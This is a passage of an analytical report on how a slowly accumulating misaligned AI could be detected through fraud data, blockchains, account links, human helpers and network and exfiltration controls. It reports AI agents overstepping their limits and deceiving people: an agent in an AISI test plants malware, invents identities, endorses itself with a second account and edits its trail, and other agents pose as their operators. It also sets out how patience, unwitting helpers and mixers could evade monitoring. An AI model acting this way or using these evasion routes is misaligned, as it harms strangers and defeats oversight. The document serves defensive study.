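The closest large body of evidence on gradual theft concerns people who steal from their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that certified examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and the median loss was $104,000.

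| Duration before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

The table doesn't show that the longest frauds took the least each month. Dividing each group's median loss by the midpoint of its duration range gives $8,000 to $15,000 a month for every group up to five years. The fraudster's position seems to matter more. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, while those by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost more than three times as much per month. People who can approve their own payments are harder to catch, which is a reason to limit what an AI agent can approve.

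The evidence on whether smaller thefts last longer is mixed. False expense claims cost about $1,900 a month and lasted a median of 18 months, longer than any other type of asset theft. But false refunds and similar tricks at the cash register cost less, about $1,200 a month, and lasted 12 months. Both amounts are far larger than the cost of a $40 server.

Tips led to the detection of 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, and management review 13%. No other method, including automated monitoring of transactions, found more than 5%. The frauds found by automated monitoring had lasted about 7 months, compared with 12 for those found through tips. Software may be good at finding the kinds of fraud that are quick to find, however, so more software might not have shortened the others.

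More than half of the tips came from fellow employees. Their tips could be less useful when the thief is an AI agent, because colleagues have fewer chances to notice odd behaviour in software. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, but nobody has a comparable list of signs for agents. Tips from customers and suppliers, who provided about a third of the total, would be less affected. Whether a person or a program placed a strange order, the supplier can ask the company about it, as long as there is someone there to ask.

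All these cases were discovered, and the ACFE acknowledges that its data don't represent every fraud. To see how much this could distort the median, suppose 200 frauds begin on the same day. Half are carried out carelessly, and employers discover them at a steady rate that would catch half within a year. The rest are carried out carefully, and it would take 20 years to catch half of those. Every fraudster leaves after five years, and any fraud not discovered by then is never discovered.

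Employers then discover about 97 of the careless frauds and 16 of the careful ones. A study of those 113 cases would find a median duration of 13 months, close to the ACFE's 12. The other 87 of the 200 frauds are never discovered, and 84 of them are careful. The real proportion of careful frauds is unknown, so we can't infer from the ACFE's figure how long a typical fraud lasts, let alone how long a careful AI would go undetected.

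The data probably also underrepresent small losses. Three quarters of the cases cost at least $22,000, probably in part because few employers pay a professional investigator to look into a smaller loss. Thefts of $480 a year could be common and still almost never appear.

### What a public blockchain reveals

Fraudsters used cryptocurrency in only 4% of the ACFE's cases, usually to launder the proceeds or pay a bribe. It would suit an AI better than it suits most employees, because software can create a cryptocurrency address without opening a bank account.

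A public blockchain is a shared record of transfers that anyone can read. Each entry shows the sending address, the receiving address, the amount and the time. An address is a string of characters with no name attached, so the record doesn't show who controls it. The record also doesn't show what a payment was for.

The most useful property of this record for detecting slow accumulation is that it doesn't expire. An investigator who links an address to an AI in the fifth year of accumulation can still read the address's transfers from the first year. She can also follow the money to other addresses without anyone's permission, whereas tracing it through bank accounts would require the cooperation of every bank along the way.

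She usually needs an exchange to attach a name to an address. Europol considers exchanges key because they convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money and back. A properly run exchange checks its customers' identities, so it has a record of who receives coins from a suspicious address. Europol warns that not all exchanges make adequate checks. Decentralised exchanges, where users trade one coin for another through software, may have no company with a duty to check anyone.

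Other services make the trail harder to follow. Mixers pass coins through several intermediate addresses to break the link between sender and recipient, and some currencies hide transaction details by design. Criminals also move money repeatedly from one currency to another. An investigator may still see coins enter a mixer, which is a reason to look closer. According to Europol, professional launderers charge 5–20% of the sum, so an AI that used them would have to take in roughly $28,000 to $34,000 to have $27,000 left for a year's inference.

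An AI that earned its money honestly would not need any of this. Blockchain investigators often work outwards from a known theft or criminal's address. If clients paid the AI for translations and it paid a hosting company, every transfer would be ordinary, and investigators would have no theft to start from.

### When ordinary agents have wallets

A cryptocurrency wallet is software that holds the secret keys for one or more addresses. Whoever has the key can spend the coins, and the blockchain doesn't record whether a person or a program used it. Trading programs have made payments without human approval for years. As companies let AI agents buy data, software and computing time, programs will control spending from many more wallets and payment cards.

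Payments at four in the morning, hundreds of tiny purchases or perfectly regular intervals between payments suggest that a machine is in charge. These signs might help detect a misaligned AI today, but they will be weak evidence of wrongdoing once lawful AI agents produce the same patterns.

A missing owner would be stronger evidence of misalignment if more lawful agents could name an accountable owner. An accountable owner is a person or company that confirms the agent is theirs, can explain roughly what it spends money on, and can stop it. Suppose AI agents control a million wallets, and 100 of those wallets belong to misaligned AIs with no accountable owner. If only half of the lawful agents can name one, about one in 5,000 of the wallets without owners will belong to a misaligned AI. If 99.9% of lawful agents can name one, about one in 11 will.

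The signature would therefore work badly in a market where respectable companies routinely let agents pay from unregistered wallets, but could work well if sellers refused such payments. It would also miss any AI with a person willing to pose as its owner, which is why the definition above requires more than a name. Such a person might struggle to explain a year of hosting payments.

### Giving each agent a legal owner

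Arbel and colleagues propose making ownership verifiable through a new legal entity, the "A-corp" or algorithmic corporation, which AIs run but identifiable humans must own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise an action as the corporation's only if it carried that certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then grant narrower permissions to other AIs.

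The proposal resembles a know-your-customer check attached to each transaction. A hosting company could verify the certificate before accepting an order, without working out whether the customer was a person or a machine. Arbel and colleagues place the identifiers for AI systems that Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 among approaches that could connect an AI's actions to a human but not tell one AI agent from another. They want A-corps to do both, and argue that voluntary adoption won't be enough, so the law would have to require A-corps.

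They argue that the AIs managing an A-corp need its money and compute for their own goals, so they have a reason to audit the agents under them and notice small losses. The freight company's staff had no such reason to care about $40. Each corporation would therefore be under constant internal audit, at least where the manager and the thief have different goals.

The A-corp scheme fails if the AI managing the A-corp is the one accumulating resources. A misaligned AI could build up the A-corp's assets for years, with a valid certificate on every payment and a human owner on file. Suppose it earns $300,000 a year, pays the owner $50,000 and keeps the rest for compute. The owner has little reason to complain, and a seller who checks the certificate finds nothing wrong. The records would at least all be under one name, so a regulator could see the holdings grow and ask the owner what they were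 for. Under today's rules, the same AI could divide its money between a bank account, an exchange and several people's names, and no single institution would see the total.

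## Watching accounts and the recruitment of people

An AI that divides its money between several names needs accounts in those names, and often people willing to lend their names. It also needs accounts to rent machines, find work and send messages. A single fake account can look ordinary for years, so platforms that search for them rely heavily on connections between accounts.

| What the platform compares | What may point to one owner | Common innocent explanation |
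|---|---|---|
| Registration times | Dozens of sign-ups within minutes from similar network addresses | A school enrols a class |
| Devices | Several accounts log in from one computer | A family or a library shares it |
| Payment and contact details | Accounts have the same card, phone number or recovery e-mail | A parent pays for the children |
| Behaviour | Accounts post similar text or keep endorsing one another | Colleagues work from one template |

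Suppose a platform has a million accounts, and one in 20 is new, has no photograph and is active mostly at night. Reviewers who looked for such accounts would have 50,000 to check, nearly all innocent. A match between two accounts can be much rarer, but a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so even rare coincidences will happen. If strangers' accounts share a trait by chance in one of every 10,000 pairs, about 50 million pairs will share it. Only about 5,000 pairs will share two independent traits that rare, and probably none will share three.

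In practice, account traits are rarely independent. People who live together may share an internet connection, a payment card and a postal address, so three matches may provide little more evidence than one. The most useful matches are those that a shared household wouldn't explain, such as two accounts that pose as strangers, log in from the same device and vouch for each other. Once an investigator establishes that one account belongs to an AI, she has a reason to check every account tied to it, even those with clean histories.

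Acting slowly weakens some of these signals much more than others. An AI that opens one account every six months has ten after five years and never produces a burst of registrations. But if the first and last accounts share a recovery address, the match is as strong as if the AI had opened them on the same day, provided the platform still has the old records.

Similar behaviour across accounts is harder to interpret. Bollinger and colleagues suggest identifying agents by a statistical fingerprint, based on their language habits, the web domains they prefer and the cloud providers they choose by default. They rate the idea's feasibility and value as medium. One difficulty is that thousands of unrelated customers may use the same model, so their accounts could show the same habits.

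### The price of a fake account

Many platforms verify new users by texting a code to a phone number. Vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes, so their prices give a rough idea of what the check costs an abuser. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, introduced an index of these prices. According to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the research paper behind it, the index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most traffic, and calculate the index from four of them at a time.

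| Country | Average price, July 2024 to July 2025 | Platform | Global average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

These prices only partly reflect the strength of a platform's checks. Accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia because of SIM card prices and photo identification rules, neither of which is specific to one platform. Prices also depend on demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, they rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because people who wanted to influence voters were buying accounts. Comparing platforms within one country removes the effect of SIM prices, but not of demand.

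Verification also sometimes fails. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another, largely because platforms had learned to recognise and block bulk providers' numbers. If both vendors had charged the US average of $0.26, a working account would have cost about $1.24 from the first and $0.29 from the second.

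Even a corrected price covers only the text-message check at registration. A cryptocurrency exchange in the index, for example, may ask for identity documents afterwards. The price also doesn't show how soon the platform closes the account. The Integrity Institute's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, based on interviews with people who do this work, notes that advertising fraud can arise at many stages after an account is created, so later checks matter too.

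The price of an account is hardly an obstacle for a patient AI. Raising it from $0.10 to $5 would add $4,900 to the cost of a thousand accounts, which might discourage someone who runs a large botnet, but only $49 to the cost of ten, which is less than the AI might spend on a day's inference.

### Accounts that lawful agents use

Because lawful agents also use online platforms, machine-like behaviour there is weaker evidence of a misaligned AI, as it is with wallets and payment cards. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an Australian gym member whose personal agent, OpenClaw, removed another member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. The user hadn't known it would do this. The request presumably reached the gym's booking system from a paying member's account.

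Suppose a platform flags accounts that are active around the clock. At first it flags 120 accounts, and criminals run 20 of them, so one alarm in six leads to a criminal. Then 10,000 customers let lawful agents run their accounts through the night. The same rule now produces 10,120 alarms, and about one in 500 leads to a criminal. Bollinger and colleagues already rate continuous activity at a non-human pace as a low-value trace because it is easy to mimic.

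Asking for an accountable owner, as with wallets, would help here too. But it wouldn't catch the gym member's agent, which had a real owner and did something its owner hadn't asked for. The owner was best placed to notice this.

### Helpers, hired workers and users

Some steps, such as signing a lease, appearing on a video call or installing a server, still require a person. People who help an AI can be useful witnesses, but what they notice depends on what they believe they are doing.

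A knowing helper understands that an AI is giving the instructions and helps anyway, for money or out of conviction. She can describe the accounts she opened, the machines she set up and perhaps what the AI plans to do next. She could go to the police, to the company that developed the model, or to a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). But she may have broken the law by then, so an offer of leniency could do more to bring her forward than a telephone hotline.

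A hired worker thinks the client is a person or an ordinary company. He may notice that the client replies within seconds at any hour and never agrees to meet, or that the firm whose server he is installing has no other visible staff. Many legitimate remote clients are like this. If he complained, it would most likely be to the freelance platform about an unpaid invoice, so he has little reason to complain about a client who pays on time. The platform can see more than he can, including whom else the client hired and for what. The payments also leave bank records.

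An AI can also persuade users during a conversation, for instance to forward a file or run a command. These users often have the best evidence, a complete transcript, which they can send to the developer, show to their employer's security team or post online. But the AI has usually convinced them that the request is reasonable. Bollinger and colleagues add that people review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Such a user might approve an odd purchase without noticing that it was odd.

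### The chance that nobody reports

Suppose n people help an AI, and each reports it with probability p in a given year. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody reports that year is

(1 − p)^n

At p = 1%, the probability that all helpers stay silent is about 50% for 69 helpers, 37% for 100 and under 1% for 500. Over t years the probability becomes (1 − p)^(n × t), so it depends on the total number of helper-years. Ten helpers over ten years are as likely to stay silent as 100 helpers over one year. Working slowly therefore gives an AI no advantage if it still needs the same number of helper-years. It does gain if it can manage with very few people, since five helpers over ten years have a 61% chance of staying silent.

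The formula assumes that helpers act independently, so it can overstate the chance of a report if they all heard the same cover story. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the story is convincing and each helper reports with probability 0.1% a year, and a 10% chance that it has an obvious flaw and the probability is 9.1%. The average is still 1%, but the chance that 100 helpers all stay silent for a year rises from 37% to 81%. For 500 helpers, it rises from under 1% to 55%. This is because the story usually convinces everyone, and each additional helper who believes it adds little to the chance of a report.

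Ordinary differences between people don't have this effect. If half the helpers would never report and the other half would each report with probability 2%, the chance that none of 100 helpers reports is 36%, almost the same as before. The danger for a monitor comes from whatever the helpers have in common. Contact between helpers can help the monitor, since one who becomes suspicious may warn the rest.

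The number p also combines three steps. A helper has to notice that something is wrong, decide to report it, and reach someone who acts. If 10% notice in a year, a fifth of those report it, and half of the reports lead to action, p is 1%. Among hired workers who don't know that their client is an AI, the share who notice might be only 1%. Then p falls to 0.1%, and even with 500 such workers, there is a 61% chance that none of them prompts action within a year. These rates are invented, but they show that recruiting people who don't understand their role can reduce the AI's risk of being caught more than recruiting fewer people does.

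It can be hard to get a report to someone who will act on it. A freelance platform might file ten complaints about odd clients as ten minor disputes. Reports can also be filtered out. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Filtering out a worthless tip is sensible, but it also meant that nobody asked who had sent it.

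### Grimes on how conspiracies leak

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate p from history, to test whether popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, were plausible given how many people would have had to keep quiet. He used three secrets that had come out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the FBI's use of flawed forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which doctors left Black men untreated. Even at his lowest estimate, about four leaks per million people per year, a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants would have had a 95% chance of exposure within about 3.7 years.

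The same figure is alarming when applied to a network of helpers. If p is four in a million, 500 people could work for an AI for ten years with only a 2% chance that anyone would report it. If p is 1%, they would have less than a 1% chance of going even a single year without a report. These values of p differ by a factor of about 2,400, and we can't tell from the formula which is closer to the truth.

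Critics say Grimes counted too many people as sharers of the secret. He included roughly 30,000 people at the National Security Agency, although many of them probably knew nothing of the programmes that Edward Snowden disclosed. If only 300 had known, the leak rate among them would have been 100 times higher than he estimated. Another objection is that Grimes could only study conspiracies that failed, which makes leaks look more common than they are. Nobody knows the size of either error, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

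The conspirators he studied also knew that there was something to hide, unlike a hired worker or a persuaded user. So his estimate is a poor guide to how people around an AI would behave, and no one has measured p for them directly. The formula is still useful for comparisons. Whatever p is, doubling the number of independent helpers squares the chance of silence, and doubling the chance that a report leads to action has almost the same effect.

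### North Korea's remote workers

Employment fraud is a closer parallel. The US government warned in May 2022 that North Korea had thousands of IT workers who took remote jobs under false identities to earn money for the state. Many of them did the work they were paid for, as an AI might if it translated documents under someone else's name.

One of the largest known schemes ran from October 2020 to October 2023. According to the US Justice Department, Christina Chapman helped such workers get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. Chapman kept the companies' laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops there, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. In December 2024, prosecutors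 charged 14 North Koreans over another scheme, which they said had earned at least $88 million over about six years.

Each of Chapman's victims saw only a small part of this. An employer who dismissed one worker for poor attendance would have had no reason to suspect that 308 other companies were affected. Other evidence showed the connections more clearly. Dozens of corporate laptops had gone to one private address. The scheme also created false tax liabilities for dozens of people whose names it used, and someone who gets a tax demand for a job she never had is likely to complain. In a related case, prosecutors said Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian man, managed as many as 871 proxy identities and supplied accounts on freelance sites. Some of the workers who used his services also worked with Chapman, so evidence about one operation helped to expose the other.

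KnowBe4, a company that trains employees to recognise security threats, discovered its own false employee much sooner. It hired him as a software engineer in July 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. His laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it, and the security team isolated the laptop the same evening. If he had only written software, he would not have triggered that alarm. These cases, like the frauds that employers discover, don't show how many such workers remain undetected. An AI would also not need to send its wages to a country under sanctions, so banks would lose one of the traces that make the North Korean schemes visible to them.

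### The Loss of Control Observatory

Users who notice something suspicious often post about it online first. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects these posts. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the Observatory's method and defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what developers or users intended. It counts an incident as "scheming-related" if the AI either acts covertly or pursues such a goal.

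Their software searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mention AI together with words for deception or alarm and that contain an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A fast language model discards clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the rest, including any screenshots, and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. To count, a post needs at least a 5, which means the evidence is clear and a mundane explanation is less likely than a scheming-related one. Finally, the researchers merge posts about the same event.

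| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first model's screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored 5. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote about the incident, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

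Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Their ratings agreed with each other at 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is a good result for such a difficult judgement, but 52 posts are too few to measure rare errors. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to two of every thousand posts it read, it would produce about 370 false reports, or roughly 40% of the 895.

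The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the five months, from 65 incidents to 319. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't think growing interest in the subject explains the increase. A later Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July, with 1,664 recorded in 2026 by the end of August. July's total was almost double June's but no higher than the total for the month to 12 March, so if the method stayed the same, the count fell and then recovered.

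An incident enters this database only if somebody notices it, considers it important and posts it on X. Most of these posters are software developers at work, according to Eastern Eye. The Observatory believes it undercounts incidents. A small monthly charge that no one questions would never appear. The counts also can't be used to find a value for p, because nobody knows how many users saw something similar and said nothing.

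The collection is more useful for learning what to look for. Some systems in it reportedly posed as their own human operators, or imitated a user's writing style to grant themselves permission. A company that relies on written approvals should therefore check that each one came from the approver's own login. Bollinger and colleagues rate such user-reported transcripts high in both feasibility and value, as they do only one other of their 12 traces. Their reasons apply best to behaviour that a user can recognise within a single conversation.

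### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to recruit real people without being told to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each had to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

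Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises later reports by Anthropic and AISI, explains that in the most serious run, the test instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 found that a test machine contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It decided to place malware in a GitHub project belonging to developers unconnected with the test, so that the machine might download it.

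The agent opened a GitHub account, proposed a change that contained malicious code, and e-mailed the maintainers, posing as a human contributor. An outside developer ran some of the agent's other code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then created another account, which endorsed the change in the public discussion and in an e-mail. When people challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A maintainer still rejected the code. AISI's investigations found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding.

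Platforms look for links between accounts, such as one appearing just in time to support another, although here people saw through the deception without a tool for finding such links. In a less familiar pattern from the runs, one agent left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found these and used them. A platform therefore can't assume that a single agent was behind an account with a continuous history.

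Refusals stopped Mythos 5 only briefly. Anthropic replayed the transcript many times without real internet access. The model began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run, but in only 13% when researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might suffer. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often acknowledged the possible harm when asked and then continued.

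The replays are weakened by two things: another Claude model invented the websites' responses, and Anthropic relied partly on automated classifiers that it couldn't fully check by hand. Three newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. AISI cautions that those models more often mentioned that they might be in a test, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

The incident is mixed evidence about slow accumulation. It shows that, to finish a task, a current model will invent people and put pressure on a stranger. But the episode lasted only from 25 to 28 July, and the agent was trying to solve a puzzle and showed no sign of wanting resources for later. Its persistence also made it conspicuous, since each refusal led to more messages and another account. A patient AI could accept the first refusal and try someone else months later, so each person would have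 only one odd request to remember.

The people who recognised the malicious code were unlikely to guess that it came from a government test, so they couldn't have warned AISI. The institute found out because its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then searched old transcripts for earlier cases it might have missed. It had scanned about 40,000 of them, containing nearly four million messages, by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

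## Watching network traffic

The route that data took out of the test machine triggered the alarm that exposed AISI's agent. Most network monitoring relies on this kind of evidence because programs encrypt most of what they send over the internet. An observer can't read an encrypted message but can still see its metadata, such as where it goes, when it is sent, and how large it is.

### What traffic shows without its content

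Suppose the freight company's agent has its $40 server running and contacts it every hour. The company could learn a good deal without decrypting anything:

| Metadata | What the agent's server might produce | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Name look-up | The agent's machine asks for the hosting company's address for the first time | An employee followed a link |
| Destination | It connects to an address that the hosting company owns | A supplier's website runs there |
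| Volume | It sends far more than it receives | A program is making a backup |
| Timing | It connects every hour, including at night | A program is checking for updates |
| Duration | One connection stays open for days | Someone left a support session running |
| New certificate | A public log lists a new site on the server | Somebody launched a website |

A certificate is a small file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right site. Issuers publish new certificates in public logs that outsiders can search. Archives of past name look-ups, known as passive DNS, record which names pointed to an address and when. Bollinger and colleagues suggest using these logs and archives to detect an AI that is copying itself to new machines. The archives are useful even when the AI accumulates resources slowly, because an analyst who identifies a server in its fifth year may still find the names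 that used its address in its first year.

Metadata can also be uninformative. Large cloud companies serve thousands of sites from shared addresses, so a connection to one of these addresses may show only that the machine contacted a popular cloud.

### From permitted destinations to an alarm

The network team begins by listing the destinations each machine may contact. The freight agent's machine might need a dozen, including the bank, the accounting software and the model provider. If a firewall blocks everything else, the agent can't reach the hosting company's website, and the team can investigate if it tries. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extreme version for AI companies that face the most capable state attackers, with no external connections from the network where a company develops and runs its most sensitive models.

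Few businesses can work that way. Where a machine needs wider access, the team records several weeks of its ordinary traffic as a baseline, then flags any destination that is new for that machine. This works much better on servers than on laptops. Suppose a company has 500 laptops that each reach 20 new sites a day, and 40 servers that each reach one new site a month. The laptops would produce 10,000 alarms a day, while the servers would produce 40 a month, few enough for one person to check. An agent that does a fixed job on its own server is therefore easier to watch than one that shares an employee's laptop.

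The team also flags beaconing, which means short, repeated connections to the same address. An employee who works 22 eight-hour days is at her desk for 176 of the 720 hours in a month, so if her machine contacts an address in all 720, software is responsible. Most such software is harmless, and a lawful agent would produce the same pattern. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, on how to stop data leaving. Its measures include monitoring for beaconing, comparing traffic with the expected volume and type, and disconnecting external links except when someone needs them.

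If an AI contacted its server only once a month, a regular pattern would take a long time to emerge, but the first connection would still trigger the check for new destinations. A reviewer needs to take that alarm seriously, because any destination she approves or overlooks becomes part of the baseline.

The last step is to keep the logs, so that an investigator who learns of a suspicious address can find out when each machine first contacted it. Metadata takes up little space. At an assumed 200 bytes per connection and a million connections a day, ten years of records come to about 730 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage, because the records also show which sites employees visited. A company could limit long-term storage to the machines that run agents.

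### Copying a model out

An AI may have to copy out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, before it can run beyond its developer's control. The weight files are unusually large. Copying 1 terabyte takes about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, and that it could block suspicious traffic when it detected unusual bandwidth use. It called these controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time. Introducing the controls also forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped its other monitoring.

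A speed limit gives people time to notice a copy in progress, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends hardware limits on a data centre's connections for this reason. The limit helps only if someone notices the copy before it finishes. At 100 kilobytes a second, the copy adds 8.6 gigabytes a day to outgoing traffic. If that traffic is normally 1,000 gigabytes a day and typically varies by 50, a running total like Page's would take about 210 days on average to raise the alarm, by which time the whole file would have been copied.

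Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* develops the idea of capping the total amount of data that can leave a data centre, rather than the speed at which it leaves. If the cap is smaller than the model, even an attacker who controls every server inside can't send out the whole model, however long they wait.

| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
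| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |
| 10 gigabytes a month | 100 months |
| 100 gigabytes over the model's lifetime | Never, since at most a tenth can leave |

A monthly cap still limits only the rate of copying, because the allowance renews. The lifetime cap must also allow for compression. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief who could retrain the model afterwards might need only about one bit per parameter. If the original file uses eight bits per parameter, the one-terabyte file would shrink to 125 gigabytes. A lifetime cap of 100 gigabytes would still prevent a full copy, but by a margin of only 25 gigabytes, and copying at 100 kilobytes a second would take two weeks instead of 116 days.

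How practical such a cap is depends on how much the model writes. A model that generates 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime, at four bytes each, would produce 40 terabytes of ordinary output, or 400 times the cap. Redwood Research proposes placing a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model would predict most of the text, so the data centre would only have to send the parts that the weaker model failed to predict.

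*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) tested how far a model's answers can be compressed. Asking the model to rewrite an answer briefly and then compressing the result reduced the answer to about 3% of its original size. In the example, this leaves 1.2 terabytes, which is still larger than the model itself. In a more radical method, a small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and improves it by asking the large model ten yes-or-no questions. Only the ten replies have to cross the boundary. If answers average 500 tokens, the replies total 25 gigabytes, well below the cap.

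The loss of quality is severe, however. On harder benchmarks, the small model then solved only 7% to 38% of the problems that it had first failed but a larger model could solve. Some of this improvement came from the extra thinking. On a school mathematics benchmark, the small model solved 23% of such problems with the large model's replies and 19% when it answered its own questions.

A strict lifetime cap is therefore more practical for a model that its developer uses only internally, since researchers can work inside the boundary. Redwood Research estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force a thief to breach the data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that serious work on them would at least provide a useful line of defence. The person who made these estimates stressed that he wasn't a security expert.

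Thiergart and colleagues also rely on the size of the weights. Their draft requires hardware that limits outbound data even if every attempt to detect a theft fails. They say this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and that otherwise the company needs other controls. They would set the limit so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales", which leaves the company to decide how long it expects an attacker to wait.

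Another approach makes it harder to hide weights in the model's ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use a separate trusted server to check whether the model would have produced each token, given the same random seed. Hiding data in an answer requires changing what the model would have written. In their test on a 30-billion-parameter model, less than 0.5% of the traffic could still carry hidden data, with a false alarm rate below 1%. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

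They point out that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be valuable. This would discourage a competitor more than a misaligned AI, since an old copy would still have the AI's goals. Their method also assumes that someone has tampered with the server. It doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights in its normal output, because the trusted server would produce the same words. The model would need access to its weights to do that, so restricting which tools can read them also matters.

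None of these limits would stop the freight company's agent from renting a server. Renting one through a website takes a few megabytes of traffic, and the agent can then send it instructions in a few kilobytes.

### Four ways to deploy an agent

How much traffic reveals depends on where the agent reasons and where it acts. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, including agents embedded in software that a vendor runs for many clients:

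| Deployment | Where the agent works | What an outsider might see | Who has better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted enterprise | In an organisation's managed cloud, using a model provider's service | Badly configured dashboards, exposed logs, leaks from unapproved AI tools | The organisation and the model provider |
| Embedded in a vendor's software | On systems the vendor supplies to many clients | The vendor's general security, published lists of software components | The vendor |
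| Hybrid | On a local machine, with reasoning at a model provider | Look-ups of the provider's name and connections to it | The machine's owner and the model provider |
| Fully local | Entirely on the operator's hardware | Flaws added to public code, leaks from unapproved AI tools | The operator |

Most of these traces would reveal an accident or a general weakness in security. Only the hybrid agent, the kind the freight company uses, produces its listed traces simply by operating. The company can also have the machine's operating system record which files the agent opens and which programs it starts. Those records would be hard for the agent to falsify, even if it could edit its own logs.

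The vendor's view across clients matters most when the thefts are small. An embedded agent may serve hundreds of clients, each of which sees only its own activity. If the agent misused $40 a month at each of 300 clients, the total would be $12,000 a month, but only the vendor could add it up. Bollinger and colleagues note that the vendor has no obligation to tell clients about patterns across its customer base.

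### The inference-provider claim

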